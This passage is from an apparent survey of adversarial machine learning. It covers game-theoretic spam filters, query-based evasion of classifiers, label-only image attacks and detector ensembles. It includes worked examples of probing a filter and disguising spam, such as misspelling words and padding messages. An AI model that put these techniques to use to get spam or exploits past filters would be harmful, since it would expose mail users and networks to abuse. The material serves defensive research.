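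Four collections of 20 blocks each gave 80 comparisons between any two filters. The table shows how many times each filter was significantly better and how many times it was significantly worse than three others.

| Filter | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Nash logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg, logistic loss | 69 / 6 | 57 / 5 | 16 / 14 |
| Nash logistic regression | 72 / 0 | 72 / 0 | – |
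| Stackelberg, linear loss | 54 / 6 | 48 / 6 | 17 / 33 |
| Minimax, after Teo and colleagues | 64 / 2 | 41 / 3 | 6 / 40 |
| Stackelberg, worst-case loss | 50 / 8 | 29 / 0 | 2 / 57 |

Brückner and Scheffer stressed that the Stackelberg filter with logistic loss won more often than it lost against every other filter. But it beat the Nash filter only 16 to 14, which is close to a tie, and the Nash filter did better against ordinary filters. The experiment gives good reason to train against some anticipated attacker, but almost none to prefer a model in which the filter moves first over one in which both sides move at once. Both worst-case filters lost heavily to the Nash filter, as one would expect if spammers aren't trying to do maximum harm.

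The later mail contained years of real changes by spammers, which makes this a harder test than most. But those spammers were not reacting to the filters under test, and mail also changes for other reasons. The game-based filters had little or no advantage on the competition mail, which covers only a few months. On the provider's mail, their advantage shrank as the training set grew from 50 to 3,200 messages, so some of the benefit may come from stronger regularisation when training data are scarce. In the 2012 experiments, computing an equilibrium took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training.

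The 2012 paper also measured how much this protection reduces performance when nobody attacks. The researchers trained logistic regression and its Nash version on the same mail, then tested them on unaltered messages and on messages altered by the equilibrium sender. The table gives the F-measures.

| Collection | Ordinary, no attack | Nash, no attack | Ordinary, attack | Nash, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
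| E-mail provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Researchers' own mail | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
| Competition | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |

On the provider's mail, the Nash filter lost 0.033 without an attack and gained only 0.013 under one. By that measure, it is worth using only if an attack is more than about 70% likely. On the mailing lists, it lost 0.003 and gained 0.018, a much better trade-off.

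The changes the sender makes at equilibrium are not always realistic. On the provider's mail, the sender facing the Nash filter added an average of 22.5 words to each spam message and deleted 31.2. The researchers did not check whether such a message could still work as an advertisement.

### Substituting one word for another

Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, criticised these games for requiring an unrestricted feature space, since many spam and malware detectors record only whether a feature is present. They proposed minimising

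Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), −1) over legitimate mail + Σ ℓ(f(O(w, xᵢ)), +1) over spam + δ‖w‖

where ℓ is a loss, δ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights, and O(w, x) is the message that a spammer would send in place of x when facing a filter with weights w. Legitimate mail stays the same. O can be any rule for predicting the attacker's behaviour, including one learned from observation.

Li and Vorobeychik also questioned the usual way of measuring an attacker's changes, which in many models is to count the features that differ from the original message. Replacing "pills" with "tablets" then counts as two changes, one word removed and one added, while deleting "pills" counts as one. A spammer would prefer the replacement, because the message with "tablets" still sells the product. Li and Vorobeychik call such replacements feature cross-substitution, and their cost function assigns a low value to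 swapping words with the same meaning.

In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik found that reducing the number of features can badly weaken a filter against an attacker who uses cross-substitution. For example, a designer might drop "tablets" from the vocabulary because "pills" carries nearly the same information. The spam "free tablets" then scores 2.0 and passes the filter.

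A mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, can find the best filter exactly. The method starts with a few possible attacks, finds the best filter against them, adds the attacker's best reply to that filter, and repeats. It handles only 10 to 30 features, far fewer than the words in a working spam filter's vocabulary.

### Retraining on every earlier attack

In *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen (2016) found a faster approximation that works with any learning algorithm. The defender trains a filter, computes the attacker's best reply for every spam message in the training data, and adds the new replies to the data as spam. The defender then retrains and repeats the process until the attacker produces nothing new. In the experiments this took 5 to 20 rounds.

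The old attacks stay in the training data, so the filter trains on the padding from every round at once. This should prevent the oscillation that Dalvi and colleagues saw in their repeated game.

The stopping rule also guarantees that the filter's total training loss is at least as high as its loss against the attacker on the same original messages, because the training data already contain the attacker's best reply to the final filter when the process stops. A low training loss therefore means a low loss against that attacker, but a high one may only reflect old attacks that no longer matter. The guarantee doesn't cover new messages, and it fails if a real attacker finds better replies than the program did. Li and colleagues proved a weaker, probabilistic version for programs that search from several random starting points.

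On the Enron collection of company e-mail, with 30 features, retraining did nearly as well as the exact method and ran much faster. With 2,000 features, ordinary filters did badly when the attacker's penalty for changing a message was small, while the retrained ones kept almost the same accuracy at every penalty level. Li and colleagues report that retraining did no significant harm when nobody attacked, but they show results for this only on images of handwritten digits. That test doesn't show whether retraining makes a spam filter block more legitimate mail, as retraining on padded spam usually does.

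### When the assumed payoffs are wrong

All of these models need some assumption about the attacker, and mail records are little help in choosing it. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρ_S, the penalty on the sender for making changes, from mail slightly newer than the training mail. Changing ρ_S had almost no effect on performance on that mail, but it did affect performance on the later test mail. They settled on values that had generally worked well across many settings of the filter's own penalty.

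In the two-by-two game, a wrong assumption about the spammer's costs can leave the owner worse off. If the campaign costs the spammer 5 instead of the assumed 8, it earns 1 even against the strict setting, so the spammer runs it. The owner, who chose that setting as a deterrent, gets −11 instead of the −10 that the ordinary setting would have given. A minimax player, who looks only at the worst outcome of each setting, would have chosen the ordinary one and given up the chance of getting −5 by deterring the spammer.

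An owner who is unsure of the spammer's costs can average over the two possibilities. If p is the probability that the campaign costs 8, the strict setting gives −5p − 11(1 − p) on average, which beats −10 when p is above one sixth. In a Bayesian game, the filter likewise has a probability distribution over the attacker's costs instead of a single value. Großhans and colleagues (2013) applied this approach to prediction in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*.

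*A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (2021) develops another way to compute the equilibrium and tests it on spam. The comparison is with a Nash filter, the special case in which the defender is certain that the attacker's costs equal their average. The researchers drew the attacker's actual costs from the same distribution that the defender assumed, so the tests show the value of allowing for uncertainty when that distribution is right. The tests by Naveiro and colleagues on mistaken guesses are more relevant to a defender who may have the distribution wrong.

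With minimax training, the defender doesn't have to guess what the attacker wants. A filter that blocks a given spam message after any K deletions does so whether the sender is greedy, malicious or careless. But the defender must still assume which changes the attacker can make, and the guarantee doesn't cover K + 1 deletions or replacing a word with a synonym.

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when the defender is wrong about the attacker's costs. They retrained filters on the assumption that these costs rise exponentially with the size of a change, then tested them against attackers whose costs rose quadratically or were low for synonym substitutions. The filters still held up well, although the test attackers searched for the best change in the way the defender expected.

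Recent work has concentrated on attackers with several equally good replies. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) extended the 2011 Stackelberg model and trained the filter against the most damaging of these replies. *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (2025) addresses evasion of models that predict a number instead of a class. These more general solutions still need evidence about what attackers want.

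In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) had volunteers rewrite ten spam and phishing messages to get them past a support vector machine. They found the volunteers much less effective than their computed attacks, and suggested that assuming an optimised attacker probably overstates the danger in many settings. They then retrained the filter against a model of the volunteers' behaviour, and it caught more of the messages the volunteers had actually written. Professional spammers have more practice and more to gain than volunteers, so they may come closer to the computed attacks.

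## How many queries an attacker needs

In these models, the attacker computes attacks from the filter's weights. A spammer with an ordinary account behind the filter doesn't know them and learns from each test message only whether it arrived. In 2005 Lowd and Meek asked how much an attacker can achieve with such membership queries, and named the problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering. Their probing for good words was a practical shortcut, but in this work they wanted guarantees.

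### A near-cheapest input from labels alone

The attacker has an ideal input xᵃ, such as the advertisement that would sell the most, and knows what it costs to send something else:

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The attacker also has one input that the classifier blocks and one that it accepts. They may submit any other input, but they learn only its label.

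The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest a(x) among all inputs that the classifier accepts. The attacker succeeds by finding an accepted input whose a(x) is at most k times this minimum. The question is whether some method can always find one using a number of queries polynomial in the number of features and the length of the numbers that describe the classifier and the two starting inputs.

The attacker doesn't need an accurate copy of the classifier and can remain ignorant of how it treats most inputs. The number of queries needed also depends on the cost function. If every accepted message were equally useful to the spammer, they could send the accepted message they already had without making any queries.

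### Line searches for continuous features

Suppose the four-word filter scores the amount of each word, and an amount can be any number. The weights are still +2.0 for "free", +2.9 for "pills", −1.5 for "meeting" and −1.0 for "thesis", with a threshold of 2.5. The spammer has a blocked message with one unit each of "free" and "pills", and an accepted one with one unit of "meeting".

The spammer first turns the blocked message into the accepted one, a word at a time. The filter still blocks the message after "free" is removed but accepts it once "pills" is removed too, so "pills" must count towards spam. By repeatedly halving the range of possible amounts, the spammer finds that a message containing only "pills" passes with up to about 0.86 units of the word. A message with 1.86 units therefore exceeds the threshold by the weight of one unit of "pills", and the spammer can measure the other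 words against that weight.

Next the attacker adds "meeting" to that message. The filter blocks it with one unit and accepts it with two. Halving the interval again, they find that it blocks 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 units and accepts 1.9375. So it takes about 1.9 units of "meeting" to offset one of "pills", close to the true figure of 2.9 / 1.5 = 1.93. The same search gives 2.9 units for "thesis".

With a linear classifier and this cost function, the lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Suppose removing a unit of "free" or "pills" costs 4, because it weakens the sales pitch, while adding a unit of "meeting" or "thesis" costs 1. One unit of cost then lowers the score by 0.5 for "free", 0.73 for "pills", 1.0 for "thesis" and 1.5 for "meeting". The ideal message is 2.4 over the threshold, so the spammer adds 1.6 units of "meeting".

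Each halving takes one more query and doubles the precision. Lowd and Meek proved that, for any ε above zero, the attacker can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum with a polynomial number of queries. The proof assumes the attacker can submit any point in feature space. In the example, measuring "free" from the same test message would require −1.45 units of the word, which no email can contain. A real spammer would have to start from a message with more "free" in it.

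### Removing and replacing words

Most spam filters record only whether a word is present, so a spammer can't add a fractional amount of a word. Even telling whether a word ever matters can be hard. Suppose the filter blocks any message that scores above 10, "offer" weighs 0.5 and all the other weights are whole numbers. Then "offer" changes the verdict only if the weights of some set of other words add up to exactly 10. Finding such a set is the subset-sum problem, which Lowd and Meek used to prove that deciding whether a word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete.

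Lowd and Meek's procedure starts from a message the filter accepts and makes it more like the one the spammer would ideally send. It first undoes single changes to the ideal message, then replaces two changes with one. The procedure treats every change as equally undesirable to the spammer.

In this example, the filter also includes "agenda", with a weight of −1.5. The spammer's ideal message contains "free" and "pills", and the spammer starts from a legitimate message containing "meeting", "thesis" and "agenda". The two messages differ in all five words, a distance of 5. The spammer sees the verdicts in the table but not the scores.

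| Test | Words the filter recognises | Score | Verdict | Cost of best disguise so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put back "free" | free, meeting, thesis, agenda | −2.0 | accepted | 4 |
| Put back "pills" | free, pills, meeting, thesis, agenda | 0.9 | accepted | 3 |
| Drop "agenda" | free, pills, meeting, thesis | 2.4 | accepted | 2 |
| Drop "thesis" | free, pills, meeting | 3.4 | blocked | 2 |
| Drop "meeting" | free, pills, thesis | 3.9 | blocked | 2 |
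| Drop both, write "fr3e" | pills | 2.9 | blocked | 2 |
| Drop both, write "pi11s" | free | 2.0 | accepted | 1 |

No disguise has a cost below 1, so the procedure has found the optimum. Without the replacement step, the cost would have been twice as high.

The procedure can stop short of the optimum, but its result never has more than twice the minimum cost. Suppose it stopped at five changes when two others would have been enough. Together those two close the gap to the threshold, so the stronger one closes at least half of it. None of the five is superfluous, so any four of them fall short of the gap. If four of them are split into two pairs, at least one pair closes less than half. Replacing that pair with the stronger change would still get the message through, so the procedure would not have stopped. Lowd and Meek's full proof also covers the case where the two sets share some changes.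 The proof requires every change to have the same cost, which is a real restriction because a spammer would much rather add "thesis" than misspell "pills".

### The cost of a disguise in queries

Lowd and Meek tested this procedure on naive Bayes and maximum-entropy filters with almost 290,000 features, trained on the Hotmail messages from their good-word experiments. The attacker could use only words from one of three lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words. To save queries, the attacker never repeated a change that had failed and tried only some of the possible pairs. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each filter and list. The figures are medians, except in the last column.

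| Word list | Filter | Words changed | Cost relative to optimum | Queries | Most queries in any run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
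| Random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

At worst, a disguise was 1.5 times as long as the optimum, well within the guarantee of 2. The optimum seems to be the best disguise possible with the same list, since shorter lists led to longer disguises but no worse ratios. Against naive Bayes, a list of 1,000 words cut the queries about tenfold and added around ten words to the typical disguise.

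The medians exclude the runs in which the attack could not start, which were 16.3% of runs for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy. In those runs, exchanging words in the body of the message never changed the classification, because other features, such as those in the header, determined it. Lowd and Meek expected that a spammer could usually succeed by changing the subject line or starting from another pair of messages, but they did not test this.

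In a poster on the same work, Lowd and Meek concluded that the algorithms were practical. They called the number of queries reasonable because a spammer can send many tests in parallel. Whether it is reasonable depends on how fast the spammer can send them: 261,000 queries take three days at one message a second and six months at one a minute. Lowd and Meek say in the paper that they designed the algorithms to be easy to analyse, and that knowledge of spam can greatly reduce the number of queries.

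### Evasion without learning the boundary

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to classifiers with at least one convex class. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A linear classifier has a convex region on each side of its boundary. An anomaly detector that accepts everything within a fixed distance of the mean has a convex accepted region. So does the single-byte version of PAYL, when packets of a given length are represented by their byte frequencies.

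Evasion is easiest when the blocked region is convex and the cost is the weighted total of all changes, as in Lowd and Meek's work. With D features, the inputs that cost at most C form a diamond around the ideal input, with 2D corners that each change only one feature. If the classifier blocks every corner, it must also block everything inside the diamond, because the blocked region is convex. The attacker can therefore use 2D queries to find out whether any input that costs at most C evades the classifier, and then try a larger or smaller diamond.

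Suppose there are 1,000 features, and the attacker initially knows only that the minimum cost lies within a hundredfold range. Six rounds narrow this to within 10%, so the attacker needs at most 12,000 queries. If some feature must not change, such as the link in an advertisement, the attacker leaves it out of the search.

With L rounds, this method needs on the order of L·D queries. Nelson and colleagues also designed a faster method that searches some directions in depth before it returns to the others, and needs on the order of L + √L·D. It saves queries only at high precision. In the example, its bound is still about 12,000, but for a precision of 1% it is about 14,000 instead of 18,000.

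Any method needs at least D queries, and at least L, to guarantee success. With fewer than D queries, the blocked points all lie in a flat slice of the feature space. The blocked region could be very thin in a direction the attacker has not tried, so that a small change in that direction would evade the classifier. In the example, the lower limit is 1,000 queries and the known methods need 12,000. The true requirement within that range is unknown.

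Learning the boundary of a convex region can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with D, because the boundary may bend differently everywhere. Evasion can take fewer because the attacker needs only one input that is near-optimal for the attacker under every classifier consistent with the answers so far, even if those classifiers disagree almost everywhere else. For linear classifiers, however, learning the whole boundary takes no more queries than evasion, as Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues note in *Classifier Evasion*, a list of open problems.

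When the accepted region is convex, checking the corners isn't enough, because the diamond may touch the region in the middle of a face. In Nelson and colleagues' method, the attacker takes a random walk through the accepted region and repeatedly cuts away the part that is too far from the intended attack. This takes about D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. For PAYL's 256 byte values, that is about a trillion, so the method is useless in practice at that size even though the number of queries is polynomial. An attacker who knows the detector's exact form might need far fewer.

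### Where the number becomes exponential

Changing the measure of cost can make a convex blocked region much harder to evade. If the cost is Euclidean distance, Nelson and colleagues proved that any method needs at least

[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D − 2)/2)

queries in the worst case to get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum. With 100 features, getting within 10% takes at least 10³⁷ queries, and getting within a factor of 2 takes about 1.3 million. To rule out a much cheaper disguise, the attacker has to surround the ideal input with blocked points whose convex hull contains a ball of nearly the same radius. A diamond has only 2D corners to check, but the number of points needed to enclose such a ball grows exponentially with D.

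Evasion can be easier than these figures suggest. An attacker who accepts a disguise with a little over ten times the minimum cost can still use the corners of the diamond, with no more than 200 queries a round. The bound also applies to the family of convex regions as a whole, so individual members can be easier to evade. A linear filter, for example, is easy to evade under Euclidean cost too, because the attacker can measure its weights.

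Lowd and Meek gave a simpler hard case, a filter that accepts only two messages out of all possible combinations of n words. An attacker who has the message less useful to them can find the other only by luck or by trying every combination, and 50 words allow about 10¹⁵. Nobody would deploy this filter, since it blocks practically all legitimate mail. A rule that blocks an input only when several conditions all hold, as some signatures do, is easier to learn. The attacker takes a blocked input, reverses one feature at a time, and knows the whole rule after n queries.

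The theory did not cover most other classifiers. In *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson and colleagues list support vector machines with curved boundaries as an open problem. They doubt that an efficient search exists in general for accepted regions in several separate pieces, since every query could miss a small piece right beside the ideal input.

### Obstacles to probing

The theory counts queries but assumes that each one is answered, takes no resources and goes unnoticed by the defender. Nelson and colleagues treat queries as a second burden on the attacker, because a long series of them takes resources and arouses suspicion. To avoid suspicion, spammers open several accounts or send their tests slowly. The convex search is especially conspicuous because it starts from the intended attack and submits variations of it. Nelson and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to measure the classifier's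 worst-case weakness, not to build a usable attack.

The attacker may also get a late or wrong answer to a query, or none at all. A spammer can check a test account to see whether a message got through, but an intruder usually can't see whether an anomaly detector has raised an alarm. Lowd and Meek left open what an attacker can learn from a noisy classifier, or by observing a classifier without sending queries. Randomised answers would make each query less informative, though in 2010 nobody had proved that they increase the number of queries an attacker needs.

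Even with reliable answers, the attacker needs a real message, packet or program for every query. Some points in feature space don't match any real input, such as a point where the value for the word "free" is −1.45.

The classifier may also change during the search. If it retrains on the attacker's test messages and treats all of them as spam, it may block the disguise before the attacker can use it. But it would also block more legitimate mail, because many of the test messages resemble it.

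Some attackers have more information than the theory assumes and so need fewer queries. If a linear classifier reveals its score as well as its label, an attacker can recover its D weights and its threshold with D + 1 queries. For the four-word filter, an empty message gives the threshold and four one-word messages give the weights. An attacker with similar training data can also do part of the search on a surrogate classifier and query the target only at the end.

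### Label-only attacks on image classifiers

Most recent research on label-only attacks concerns neural networks that classify pictures. Attackers don't face two of the obstacles there, because they get an answer to every query and any grid of pixel values is a valid picture. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a search that resembles the line searches of 2005. They choose a direction in which every pixel value goes up or down by the same amount, and measure how far the picture must move in that direction before its label changes. Then they reverse the direction for blocks of pixels and keep each reversal that shortens the distance.

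The attack was tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and on the larger photographs of ImageNet. The table shows the share of pictures for which the attack stayed within the permitted change. That change is given as a percentage of the full range of a pixel value.

| Goal | Pictures | Permitted change | 500 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
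| Any wrong label | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 16.9% | 28.5% | 56.6% |
| Any wrong label | ImageNet | 3% | 46.7% | 67.6% | 93.9% |
| One chosen label | CIFAR-10 | 3% | 14.4% | 31.3% | 81.0% |
| One chosen label | CIFAR-100 | 3% | 2.3% | 5.3% | 30.4% |
| One chosen label | ImageNet | 20% | 17.1% | 24.6% | 40.2% |

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 features and an ImageNet picture at the usual size has about 150,000, so many attacks succeeded with fewer queries than features. This doesn't contradict the lower bound of D queries, which applies to methods guaranteed to work on every classifier with a convex blocked region. A neural network's regions need not be convex. An image attack also only has to stay within a fixed limit, even if it is far from the optimum, and it doesn't have to succeed on every picture, because researchers just count the failures.

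The attacks also exploit regularities that a worst-case analysis can't assume. By the formula in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an attacker must try about 15 trillion random directions on a CIFAR-10 picture for a 50% chance of finding one slightly aligned with the direction in which the network's error grows fastest. Neighbouring pixels tend to need changes of the same sign, so reversing the sign for whole blocks of pixels finds a useful direction far sooner.

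In *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) still call the number of queries "prohibitive" and a major obstacle to practical use, although their own method needs fewer queries than 13 earlier methods. A spammer can spread the queries over a campaign of millions of messages, while these image attacks need new queries for every picture.

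Training on adversarially altered images can raise the number of queries an attacker needs much further. When Yuan and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained this way, their success rate at forcing a chosen label after 5,000 queries fell from 81.0% to 5.7%. The evidence for monitoring queries is less encouraging. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight, a defence that looks for attacks in the sequence of queries, detected none of their attacks. However, they tested their own attack, and a defender who knew its pattern might adjust the monitor to catch it.

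## Combining several classifiers to make evasion costlier

Many working detectors combine several classifiers. SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, runs several hundred tests on each message, including a statistical text classifier. It adds up the scores of the tests that fire and blocks the message if the total reaches a threshold, normally 5. Snort, an open-source intrusion detector, raises an alarm if any of its rules matches. Designers can easily add a test to either system when a new attack appears. Combining classifiers also seems to make evasion harder, because an attacker has to fool several at once.

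Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009), in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*, pointed out that the case for this second advantage was mostly intuitive. Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009) gave a reason to doubt it in *Robustness of Multimodal Biometric Fusion Methods against Spoof Attacks*, showing that an impostor who faked only one trait could get past a biometric system that checks several. If such a system adds up its match scores, an excellent fake fingerprint can make up for a poor match on the face.

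### Eleven views of the same packet

*Using an Ensemble of One-Class SVM Classifiers to Harden Payload-based Anomaly Detection* (Perdisci, Gu and Lee, 2006) describes an ensemble built to resist blending attacks, which give an exploit the byte frequencies of normal traffic. Each classifier counts pairs of bytes separated by a gap, as in the defence Fogla and colleagues suggested, but the gaps are fixed instead of random. In the word "index", the pairs are *in*, *nd*, *de* and *ex* with no gap, and *id*, *ne* and *dx* with a gap of one byte.

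The frequency of a pair with a gap of ν bytes is the sum of the frequencies of all the longer runs that begin and end with that pair:

p(β₁, β_ν₊₂) = Σ p(β₁, β₂, …, β_ν₊₂), summed over all values of the bytes in between

Counting pairs therefore captures some information about longer runs with far fewer features. Each gap has 65,536 possible pairs, while a detector that counted every run of seven bytes would need 256⁷ features, about 72 quadrillion.

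Perdisci and colleagues used gaps from 0 to 10, which gave them eleven classifiers. For each one, they merged the 65,536 pairs into a small number of groups, 40 in the version that did best. The classifiers were one-class support vector machines, which learn a boundary around normal traffic. Such a machine accepts a packet z if

Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖xᵢ − z‖²) ≥ ρ

where the xᵢ are packets from the training data, αᵢ is the weight of each, γ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and ρ is a threshold. A packet that resembles enough of the training packets passes. The ensemble decides by majority, so it flags a packet when at least six of the eleven classifiers do.

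The researchers trained on one day of requests to their department's web server, about 384,000 packets, and measured false positives on the next four days, about 1.3 million packets. They tested 18 attacks. Ten were exploits from the internet, one was the Windows Media exploit that Fogla and colleagues had used, and six were versions of it padded by CLET. The last was a blending attack designed to evade the version of PAYL that counts pairs of neighbouring bytes. An attack counted as detected if the system flagged at least one of its packets. The table gives the share of normal packets that each system flagged when it detected 17 attacks and when it detected all 18.

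| Detector | 17 attacks | All 18 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| PAYL, single bytes | 0.15% | 4.0% |
| PAYL, byte pairs | 0.02% | not even at 11.3% |
| Ensemble of eleven classifiers | 0.004% | 0.49% |

In every case, the blending attack was the last to be detected. The ensemble caught the other 17 attacks with about 50 false alarms in four days, but catching the blending attack as well raised the number of false alarms to about 6,500.

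This result shows that a disguise made for one detector can fail against another. It doesn't show how hard the ensemble is to evade, because nobody made a disguise for the ensemble. One of the single classifiers in the experiment did even better. It applied PAYL's distance measure to pairs of neighbouring bytes, merged into ten groups, and detected all 18 attacks with about 0.1% false positives. Perdisci and colleagues still preferred the ensemble because they thought an attacker could easily adapt the blending attack to a single classifier, but they didn't try adapting it to either system.

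They did argue that evading the ensemble would be much harder. An attacker has to fool six of the eleven classifiers, for example those with gaps from 0 to 5. A disguise that matched the normal frequencies of all seven-byte runs would also match those six sets of pairs, and the greedy method behind the blending attack is less likely to succeed with longer runs. They concluded that the attacker needs to imitate seven-byte runs, but their argument shows only that doing so would be enough. The attacker just needs six sets of pair frequencies, each merged into 40 groups, to look sufficiently normal. That may well be harder than fooling PAYL, but they didn't measure how much harder.

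Using several classifiers also did little to improve accuracy. On a scale where 1 is perfect detection at false-positive rates up to 10%, the best ensemble averaged 0.9892 and the best single support vector machine averaged 0.9887. When the researchers combined eleven classifiers that used PAYL's distance measure, the ensemble scored 0.976, while its best member scored 0.997 alone. They suspected that these classifiers made the same errors, which a vote cannot correct.

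Ariu and Giacinto, with Perdisci and others, developed the design further in *McPAD* (2009). Besides majority voting, McPAD can average or multiply the classifiers' probabilities or take the lowest or highest, according to slides from a Stanford course. It was very accurate against attacks that carry executable code, including polymorphic ones, at very low false-positive rates. For blending attacks, *McPAD* reports that the detection rate was still relatively high "in some cases". Ariu and Giacinto also stress that a useful intrusion detector may need a false-positive rate of 0.001% or less, because real attacks are so rare that false alarms would otherwise far outnumber them. The 2006 ensemble needed a rate nearly 500 times higher to catch its one blending attack.

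Later work doesn't clearly favour the ensemble. Vu and co-authors report that POCAD, which uses one support vector machine on a generalised form of the same byte pairs, outperforms McPAD. The method may also depend on the kind of traffic. In the 2006 web requests, knowing one byte removed on average more than half of the uncertainty about another byte up to eleven positions away. Protocols that carry binary data may have less of this structure. *N-Gram against the Machine*, a study of such protocols by Hadžiosmanović, Simionato and colleagues, calls the practical effectiveness of anomaly detectors a "still unanswered question".

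### Adding detectors to a filter

Spam filters usually grow by adding tests for new tricks. Biggio and colleagues modelled this in 2009 with the utilities that Dalvi and colleagues had used for their spammer. The filter has N detectors, gives a message x the scores s₁(x), …, s_N(x), and blocks it if they add up to at least t. The spammer can change any score, at a cost equal to the size of the change:

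W(x, x′) = Σᵢ |sᵢ(x) − sᵢ(x′)|

The cost of evading the filter is therefore at least the gap, Σᵢ sᵢ(x) − t. As in the 2004 game, the spammer evades the filter only if the gain exceeds the cost.

Suppose the threshold is 5, a spam message scores 5.6, and the spammer gains 1 if it gets through. Evasion costs 0.6, so the spammer disguises the message. If the filter's owner adds a detector that gives the same message another 0.7, the old disguise leaves the score at about 5.7, still above the threshold. A new disguise would cost 1.3, more than the spammer would gain, so the spammer gives up on this message. The new detector has improved detection and made evasion costlier, but it may also add 0.7 to a legitimate message that has the same feature and push it over the threshold.

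The researchers used SpamAssassin and the TREC 2007 collection, which contains 25,220 legitimate messages and 50,199 spam messages that one mail server received between April and July 2007. They trained the text classifier on the first 10,000 messages and tested the filter on the rest. They began with 119 of SpamAssassin's tests and added 100 at a time until they had 619. After each addition, they measured how the filter did against the spammer's old strategy, then worked out the spammer's best new strategy. They ran everything twice, once with a gain of 1 for the spammer and once with a gain of 5. Because the threshold was 5, it was worthwhile for the spammer to disguise spam that scored less than 6 in the first case and less than 10 in the second.

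As the number of tests grew, the filter did better, apart from a slight drop between 419 and 519 tests, and the spammer gained less and less from adapting. In the later rounds, a spammer who kept the disguise that had worked against the previous version of the filter did worse than one who sent undisguised spam, because the filter caught most of the disguised messages and disguising them still reduced the spammer's gain.

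However, Biggio and colleagues altered no messages. They subtracted the necessary amount from the scores and assumed that some real change to the message would have that effect. This assumption favored the spammer, who may have no way of lowering some of the scores. But measuring the difficulty of evasion by the change in score nearly guarantees the result, because any detector that adds to the score of spam, with the threshold unchanged, makes evasion harder by the same amount. In a real message, writing "pi11s" for "pills" might defeat both an old test and a new one, in which case the new test would create no extra work for the spammer.

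The order of the tests was artificial too. SpamAssassin's documentation doesn't record when its developers introduced each test, so the researchers added the tests based on the text classifier first and the rest alphabetically. The experiment therefore doesn't reproduce the usual sequence, in which spammers invent a trick and developers then write a test for it.

### Splitting the signs between classifiers

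The same chapter examined dividing a fixed set of features among several classifiers and blocking an input if any of them flags it. This is a logical OR, as in Snort. Each feature is a binary sign of malice, and none has a negative weight. The attacker knows the whole system and can remove any sign with equal effort. Biggio and colleagues defined the hardness of evasion as the smallest number of features an attacker must change, averaged over malicious inputs.

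Suppose a filter checks for six signs of spam, with weights of 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and blocks any message that scores 4 or more. A spam message with all six scores 9. The spammer removes the heaviest signs first. Removing the 3 and the 2 leaves a score of 4, so the spammer must remove a third sign to get through.

Now suppose the designer splits the signs into two groups, with weights of 3, 1, 1 and 2, 1, 1, and blocks a message if either group scores 2 or more. In the first group, removing the sign with weight 3 leaves a score of 2, so the spammer has to remove a second sign. The second group also still scores 2 after the spammer removes its heaviest sign, so evasion now takes four changes, two in each group.

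Requiring the extra change also means blocking some legitimate messages that the single filter would allow. A legitimate message with only two weak signs scores 2, well below the single filter's threshold, but the split filter blocks it if both signs belong to the same group. The split filter also blocks a message whose only sign is the one with a weight of 2.

In this example, the gain comes entirely from the lower thresholds. A single filter with a threshold of 3 also forces the spammer to make four changes, and it still accepts the legitimate message with two weak signs. The split filter blocks every message that this single filter blocks, plus some others. To be fair, the two designs should therefore be compared at the same false positive rate.

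The experiment differed slightly from this. The researchers trained a single linear support vector machine using all 549 SpamAssassin tests that fired on at least one message in the TREC collection, and compared it with ensembles of three and eleven members. One member of each ensemble was SpamAssassin's text classifier. The others were support vector machines, each given a random share of the remaining tests. The researchers trained every classifier on 2,000 messages, tested it on 55,419, and repeated the experiment five times. Because a false alarm by any member blocks the message, they weighted a false positive 1,000 times as heavily as a false negative for the ensemble members, compared with 100 times for the single classifier.

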